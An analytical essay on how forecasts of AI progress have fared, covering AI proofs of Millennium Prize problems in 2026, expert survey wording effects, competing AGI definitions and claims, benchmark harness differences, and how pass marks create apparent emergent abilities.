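In 2012, a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The result was an excellent indicator of progress in computer vision, and the same methods soon worked on medical scans. In November 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

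The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. She cites a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, taught, and talked to patients and other doctors. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

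Unlike Hofstadter, Hinton expected AI to reach the marker soon, and he was largely right. His mistake was to infer from one skill that AI could do a whole job. However, employment is an imperfect test of his prediction, because law, insurance and habit can keep people in a job that a machine could do, and cheaper interpretation of scans can increase demand for them.

Self-driving cars are a cleaner example of expecting the rest too soon, since the skill was always driving. Robot cars drove through a mock city in an American government contest in 2007. Sixteen years later, according to Second Thoughts, they had covered millions of miles without a driver but were still not ready for general use. Engineers kept finding new problems, such as people disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Each success exposed the cars to situations that weaker cars never reached, so the remaining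 work looked smallest at the start.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest recent forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before AI solved any.

The research project AI Impacts regularly surveys AI researchers about when AI will be able to do various tasks, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem of this rank. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results from autumn 2023. About 250 researchers considered each task, and each gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For the mathematical problem, this was 27 years away, or about 2050.

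AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 participants (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The median date for the mathematics question was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The expected date had therefore moved later during a year of fast progress.

Other forecasters expected a solution sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected forecasts from AI experts, and the forecasting website Metaculus opened the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* in October 2024.

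| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can solve a problem of this rank | 50% by about 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | the same | median about 2054 |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters, mid-2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | median December 2035 |

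These events differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable. The AI Impacts question has the loosest condition, since it counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. A task solved in September 2026 may therefore have already been feasible in September 2025.

### What AI had proved by November 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. The proof shows that it can, because the speed of a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time.

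OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company found the proof. Its staff gave different versions of the problem to groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this result and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

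The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had called it "no closer to being solved", just after Anthropic announced that Claude, when asked to settle the hypothesis, had failed but found a new result on a related question.

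Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the successful proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted every step.

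Even then, forecasters were surprised. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

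People guided both of these proofs, so a strict reader could deny that AI solved the problems alone. But guidance does not explain all of AI's success in mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article by Konstantin Kakaes. Kakaes contrasts the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, with the months Alpöge spent working with Claude.

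Several other abilities had not kept up, most clearly explanation. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A human mathematician who proves a theorem can normally explain it, so few people would have thought to list explanation as a separate ability. In Mollick's tests the same month, another Claude model failed to detect that its literature course was dull.

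It is less certain whether AI lags in choosing what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. The scientists often asked it to suggest directions for research, but usually supplied the specific question themselves. They also followed up on about a third of its answers. These habits may reflect what scientists enjoy or trust rather than what the model can do.

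### Was it only a matter of speed?

The AI researchers may have underestimated how fast AI would improve at everything. In that case, marker tasks would have little to do with their forecasting errors.

One way to check whether the researchers misjudged only the general speed of AI progress is to compare tasks. In 2023, they expected a proof on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem to take 27 years, but it took about three. If only the general speed was wrong, other tasks should also take about a ninth as long as they expected.

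| Task | Wait expected in autumn 2023 | Date if progress was nine times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 years | early 2025 |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 17 years | autumn 2025 |
| Research and write such a paper | 19 years | late 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 22 years | spring 2026 |
| Solve a problem of Millennium rank | 27 years | autumn 2026 |

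Inferring from one task works rather well within mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem about points in the plane. But no robot could wire a house in autumn 2025. The researchers had put wiring ten years before the Millennium problem, and the order turned out to be reversed. A single error about the speed of progress can't explain the reversal, because it would shift every date without changing the order.

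The reversal doesn't prove that the researchers treated mathematics as a marker for general intelligence. They may just have assumed that a problem people had failed to solve for a century would also take machines a long time. There is some evidence that they did treat it as a marker. Their date for the Millennium problem was three years later than the same survey's date for machines outperforming people at every task, which is inconsistent if "every task" includes mathematics. However, each person answered questions about only four of the 39 tasks, so the two dates come from different groups.

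Forecasts for shorter periods were also much closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the top score on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. However, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* shows that people who answered before OpenAI's o3 scored 24% had guessed too low. Forecasters with up-to-date scores could therefore judge a year of progress in mathematics quite well, but they had trouble connecting those scores to a famous open problem.

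Todd says both causes affected his own forecast, which gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He underestimated how quickly AI would master difficult problems with known answers, which is an error about speed. He also expected a larger gap between such problems and "genuinely novel insights". That belief resembles a stage model in which original discovery is a higher level that AI reaches later.

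To separate the causes, researchers could ask each forecaster how likely AI is to do several unrelated tasks by a certain date if it has solved a Millennium problem by then, and how likely if it hasn't. A large difference would mean that the forecaster treats the problem as a marker of a whole stage. Someone who has only underestimated the speed of progress would give dates that are too late for every task, but wouldn't necessarily link the tasks so closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also collected 1.7 million words of explanations from its participants, which researchers could search for this kind of reasoning.

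### When one task does predict others

Progress on ImageNet and in language both predicted wider progress, and there is a good case that progress in mathematics does too. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system used a general model, unlike Deep Blue. OpenAI chose to try the Millennium problems partly because this model had already achieved unprecedented results across the company's benchmarks. Those broad gains fit the general capability factor, on which tests of mathematics, science and coding all have positive weights. But the wider improvement was visible before the proof, so the proof confirmed it but gave no advance warning.

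Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, draws a much stronger conclusion from the Riemann proof. Williams quotes him calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". People had named this sign in advance, which prevents anyone from picking a convenient one later, but Hofstadter had also named chess in advance. Williams thinks the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models which solve the hardest problems there could still struggle to plan a wedding.

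A narrower inference, from the proof to AI research, is easier to defend. Williams notes that the proof seems similar to the mathematical work involved in improving AI models. AI research also shows signs of having accelerated. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Both kinds of work involve long chains of reasoning and produce many results that a computer can check. This is a specific reason to expect them to improve together, and there is no comparable reason to expect progress in wiring houses.

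Once a general system exists, people can test its other abilities directly, which is more reliable than inferring them from its success on one marker task, such as proving a theorem. Marker tasks are more useful for forecasting systems that nobody has built yet, provided the forecaster says in advance which other abilities should arrive with the marker and why.

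## One word for many events: how forecasts of AGI come apart

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2056 may hold the same beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Forecasters use the word AGI both for the point when AI reaches human level at most tasks and for the point when it does so at all tasks. These points come at different times if some abilities reach human level later than others.

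### How identical beliefs produce different dates

Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each will take ten years to arrive on average. The arrival times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a missing ability arrives in the next month is always the same, however long people have waited for it. While all ten are missing, the average wait for the next arrival is 10/10 = 1 year. With nine missing it is 10/9 years, and the last ability takes another ten years by itself. Adding up these steps gives the average wait for the kth arrival:

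wait = 10/10 + 10/9 + … + 10/(11 − k)

| What the forecaster calls AGI | Abilities needed | Average wait if independent | Average wait with a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the abilities | 5 | 6.5 years | 9.1 years |
| Most abilities | 6 | 8.5 years | 10.9 years |
| Nearly all | 9 | 19.3 years | 16.4 years |
| All | 10 | 29.3 years | 18.2 years |

Someone who holds these beliefs at the end of 2026 can therefore forecast AGI for 2035 if the term means six abilities, or for 2056 if it means ten. The last ability alone accounts for ten of those 21 years.

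The right-hand column adds a shared cause of progress. Each ability can now arrive in two ways: through work on that ability alone, or through a general breakthrough that supplies everything still missing. Each route takes 20 years on average, and since either is enough, the average wait for any single ability is still ten years. With m abilities missing, the next event takes 20/(m + 1) years on average, and the chance of getting that far without the breakthrough is (m + 1)/11. Multiplying the two shows that each further ability adds an average of 20/11 years, or about 1.8, whatever the value of m. The gap between "most" and "all" shrinks from 21 years to about seven. If the breakthrough were the only route, all ten abilities would arrive together and every definition would be met at the same time.

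The general capability factor suggests that real abilities share causes. But an ability still missing after years of general progress is probably one that general progress helps least. Long-term memory was one such ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The last ability could therefore take much longer to arrive, even if the other nine arrive almost together.

### Every task and every occupation

Such differences should appear when researchers ask the same experts about two definitions. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues did this, and the result was stranger than the example suggests. Its 2,778 participants had all published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In answer to another question, 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both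 groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Uneven abilities can't explain a gap of 69 years here, because both questions are about "all" rather than "most". An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues found the same reversal, by more than 60 years, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

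They don't know the cause but list several possible ones. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have read "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as excluding it, or they may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. The question about occupations also came after questions about specific jobs (truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers) and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This last explanation seems especially plausible, because a person who has just pictured the hardest job has the tenth ability in mind, while "every task" is easy to read as "the usual tasks".

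The largest group of jobs that people named, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical occupations, followed by the sciences with 77. Three years later, AI was solving long-open problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Automating some of a job's tasks doesn't automate the whole job, as the case of the radiologists showed, but AI researchers evidently had a poor idea of which abilities AI would acquire last.

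### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question also changed the forecast date. Half of the participants received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years, while the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. For the question about tasks, those who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away.

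*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw survey answers, before any curve-fitting. When participants were asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the probability of this happening within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. For occupations rather than tasks, the median date for a 50% chance was 70 years away, and the median probability within 50 years was 10%.

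Individual answers varied widely around these medians. Among the people who gave a year for the 50% point on tasks, the 15th percentile was seven years away and the 85th was 50. The participants do not seem to have known how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far their views on this date differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Sharing a term may contribute to this impression of agreement, since two people who both talk about human-level AI have no reason to compare dates for anything more specific.

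Adamczewski proposes merging the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate, partly because the press has reported the earlier date far more often. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also recommends showing the spread of opinion, which is clearly an improvement. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. The merging is harder to defend, and Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in it. Averaging may cancel some of the errors caused by wording if both questions describe one event, but if the experts had two events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either.

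The survey is still useful for tracking changes in expert opinion, because its wording stayed nearly constant. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years closer, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Even though the event is poorly defined, a shift like this can indicate that experts have become more impressed with AI.

### What forecasting platforms actually ask

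Forecasting websites have to define their terms more precisely than this, because somebody has to decide who was right. They write down conditions, and the event being forecast is then whatever meets those conditions.

The easier of Metaculus' two well-known AGI questions concerns "weakly general AI" and has four conditions. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post in which Mollick counted three of them as met: a weak form of the Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and a good score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Only the condition involving a classic Atari game was left. But a different model had met each of the three conditions, which matters if "weakly general AI" is supposed to describe a single system.

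The harder question, about the first "general AI", does require one unified system. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer at least 90% of a large set of exam questions correctly, do well on a coding test, and assemble a detailed model of a 1:8 scale Ferrari from written instructions. An AI that could do all the world's office work would not meet these conditions if it could not assemble the model car.

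In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a median of October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one. By mid-2026, the medians on Metaculus were September 2027 and November 2030. The forecast for the harder milestone moved two and a half years earlier, while the easier one moved by about six weeks. This difference makes more sense if the easier question now depends on whether anybody will bother to run a particular old video game under the required conditions than if both dates measure confidence in AI progress in general.

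Other platforms use "AGI" for different kinds of events. *Forecasting AGI* describes a question on the prediction market Manifold that defines AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a person can, without requiring a robot or a fixed test. It suggests that the different conditions may explain why Manifold and Metaculus gave different forecasts. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* reproduces the rules of a market that pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI. Traders there are forecasting an announcement, which depends on the company's lawyers and marketing as well as its models.

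### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." It is unclear whether this counts as an official announcement, so people could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even under a rule based on a company's statements. Five days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

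Others reached their verdicts in different ways. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester applied a definition it had written in August 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, has its own definition. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed researchers including Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness.

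| Source of the verdict | What counts as AGI | Has it arrived? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brockman | not stated | yes, in his personal view |
| Huang | not stated | yes |
| Forrester | software that pursues goals across fields by learning skills, collaborating and building tools | yes, at the first of four stages |
| Agüera y Arcas | generality, which came with mastery of language | yes, by 2023 |
| ARC Prize | learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | not claimed |
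| Bach | learning and reasoning much better than people, from much less reading | no |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas judges a system by how many things it can do and Bach by how efficiently it learned to do them.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. It therefore compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. These include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, taking a university degree as a robot, holding down ordinary jobs, and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who regard success at eight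 as strong evidence of generality.

Astra's published results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The only evidence the Society could cite on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The Society also warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a stronger internal model had found. OpenAI could have AGI even if Astra is not AGI, because several systems could cover the list between them.

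### One model, two scores

Even on a single test, the same model can get different scores depending on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees and what it can carry over from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

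ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model writes notes, and only those it saves remain available throughout the game. The second harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the second, which cost a third less. At low effort the gap was wider, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

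OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness understated an earlier model's ability. The complaint has some force, because a model that loses its reasoning between moves has a handicap that human players, who remember what they were thinking, did not have. But the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies and leaves the model's notes open to inspection. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the surrounding software. But definitions of AGI usually refer to a "system", and none of those in the table above specifies whether the system includes its harness.

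ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions each level takes. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models scored below 1% earlier in the year. By November, three companies had models above 97%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%. The organisation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most human work lacks.

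### Should forecasters give up the word?

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks the term "AGI" is now almost useless. She compares it to a cloud of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the term indicated a direction that everyone understood. The differences between definitions would have mattered little if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person. But progress has been uneven, and today's systems are inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. One person now uses "AGI" to mean a chatbot with a search tool, while a listener imagines AI that runs a civilisation without people.

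Toner would replace "AGI" with terms that suit the speaker's purpose. Someone who predicts a sudden change should name its trigger, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that can maintain its own supply of energy and chips and so no longer needs people. Someone who means only that AI has far to go can say that, or use "superintelligence", which she thinks is still distant enough to be a useful term. By her reasoning, that term will also stop being useful once AI gets close to superintelligence.

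Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further in *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that no definition would help because no level of capability produces sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious and whose consequences were immediate. They argue that neither would be true of AGI.

They consider whether people would recognise AGI, and divide its definitions into three kinds. Some refer to effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but these describe the world as much as the system, and nobody can test them in a laboratory. Others refer to humanlike understanding, which nobody can observe directly. The rest refer to test results, which a system can achieve without being useful. The events of September 2026 support their argument, because well-informed people looked at the same model and disagreed about whether it was AGI.

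Their case against immediate consequences has four parts, which are not equally convincing:

- **The economy.** Businesses need decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. This is a good reason to expect a delay, though AI spreads over existing networks and may help with its own adoption.
- **World power.** Knowledge about AI leaks between countries too quickly for the first to build AGI to keep a lasting lead. They acknowledge that some people consider even a few months decisive, and disagree.
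- **Loss of control.** Capability is what a system can do, and power is what people allow it to do, so a more capable system need not be a more powerful one. This shows that disaster does not follow from capability alone. It gives less comfort if companies keep extending what their systems may do.
- **Superintelligence.** AI that does AI research will still run into limits on data, computing power and experiments. They admit that they could be wrong and recommend early warnings of self-improvement, but they point out that a system could be AGI by most definitions and far from improving itself, or the other way round.

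The last point is the most useful for forecasting because it makes their argument advice about which thresholds to watch, rather than a denial that thresholds exist. They go too far in concluding that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for anyone, if only because some contracts depend on such a declaration.

The term AGI is still useful as the name of a direction. People who spoke of AGI in 2005 correctly anticipated systems that can attempt almost any intellectual task, and later disagreement about which systems count as AGI doesn't make them wrong. Similarly, travellers from Edinburgh can know the way to London and still disagree about where the city begins. But the term doesn't help anyone forecast a date for AGI, because that requires a definite criterion for when it has been reached.

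### Keeping the forecasts and stating the event

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping AGI forecasts and being explicit about what they predict. It distinguishes eight definitions of AGI and three moments a forecast might refer to: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In exercises that RAND held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

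Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They see value in the forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely. They suggest tying plans to observable signs, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or doing more than half of AI research.

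The review also shows how easy it is to confuse the definitions. It describes the 2023 survey's date for full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the question was only about feasibility. Grace and colleagues suspected that some of their participants had misread the question in the same way. Elsewhere the review attributes to the survey a milder definition from an older study, under which machines need only match a typical human in most professions, although the survey question covered every task. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and its human authors did not catch these errors when they checked it.

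Forecasters therefore need to state the event precisely, but some events are also easier to forecast than others. In the example of the ten abilities, adding a shared cause moves the date for all ten from 29 years away to 18, and nobody knows how strong the shared causes of AI progress are. The expected number of abilities after ten years, however, is 6.3 with or without the shared cause, because it depends only on the forecast for each ability.

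## How pass marks turn steady improvement into apparent steps

A forecast for a single ability still needs a rule for when a system has that ability. The rule is often a pass mark, such as counting an answer only if all of it is right, or counting an ability as present once scores are clearly above zero. This can make gradual improvement look like the sudden start of a new stage. It also makes a system below the mark look further from success than it is.

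### A task of 50 steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the chance of finishing the task is p⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of finishing the task | Steps completed with 50% probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% | about 14 |
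| 98% | 1 | 36.4% | about 34 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 693 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the average number of mistakes falls only from five to half a mistake, but the system goes from almost never finishing to usually finishing. If the first system attempts 100 such tasks, it has about a 60% chance of finishing none of them, in which case the testers will record the ability as absent.

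The last column follows from the same formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the formula to argue that gains in per-step accuracy can look progressively smaller while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially. In its experiments, real models' accuracy did not stay constant throughout a long task, and the models sometimes corrected their own mistakes, so the table illustrates the mechanism but can't predict how a particular model will do.

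The step is real for someone who needs the finished result. A customer gains nothing from a tax return with five errors instead of ten, so a pass mark is the right measure of when the system becomes useful to that customer. But it is a mistake to infer that the system itself changed suddenly, or that a system scoring 0.5% has made little progress.

### Why 2% to 4% is a large gain

A similar distortion affects ordinary benchmark percentages. Benchmarks contain questions of varying difficulty, and the score of a steadily improving model often follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

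score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. Equal steps in x multiply the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by the same factor. A rise in score from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds, from 2/98 to 4/96. The same step in x raises a score of 10% to 18.5%, but a forecaster who extrapolates linearly from the earlier two-point gain expects 12%.

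The gap grows quickly if the model makes this much progress every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line forecast | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Logistic curve | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 42% | 60% | 86% |

The straight line reaches 50% after 24 years, while the curve reaches it after five and a half. Above 50%, a straight-line forecast overestimates progress instead of underestimating it. Someone who extends the 18-point gain between years 5 and 6 will expect a score above 100% by year 9, when the curve is at 93%.

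In October 2026, Todd admitted he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, rather than 10% to 12%. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the same date, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

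The shape of the curve explains only part of the error. AI went from 40% to 94% in about nine months, which, measured by odds, is as much progress as going from 2% to 32%. Todd's second reason is that he expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

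Researchers argued about the same problem in 2022 and 2023, because some abilities seemed to appear abruptly in larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plotted scores against training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of computation and then rose sharply.

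| Task | Model family | Computation at which scores were clearly above chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| The same | LaMDA | 10²³ FLOP |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last task shows how a flat score can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times as much computation.

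Wei and colleagues considered whether strict scoring had caused the jumps. On six tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the right answer. Among small models, the loss fell with size even though scores stayed flat. They thought strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right, and because they couldn't tell from the loss when the score would rise.

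Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring explained much more. Their model applied the calculation for the 50-step task to the digits of an answer instead of steps. They tested it on the GPT-3 family using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump became a smooth improvement when they counted the digits that needed correcting instead of requiring the whole answer to be right. Even the smallest model scored above chance when they kept all-or-nothing scoring but added many more questions.

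They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other, multiple-choice grading, also has a pass mark, because it gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. When the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps on the multiple-choice tasks disappeared. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

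The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since Wei and colleagues had already found smooth progress while scores stayed flat. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the metric removes many jumps, but they could rescore only the few model families whose outputs were available.

### Which jumps survive a change of metric

Later researchers found some jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, whether performance is measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score.

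Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring hadn't created it. But the share of successful models increased gradually with size. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they see a jump when the model at one size happens to fail and the model at the next size succeeds.

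In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of the Pythia language model during training, with ten seeds each. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of a model. By then the model had learned which earlier symbols to attend to. Copying this attention pattern into the version from just before the jump gave that version most of the ability. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, but the timing varied randomly.

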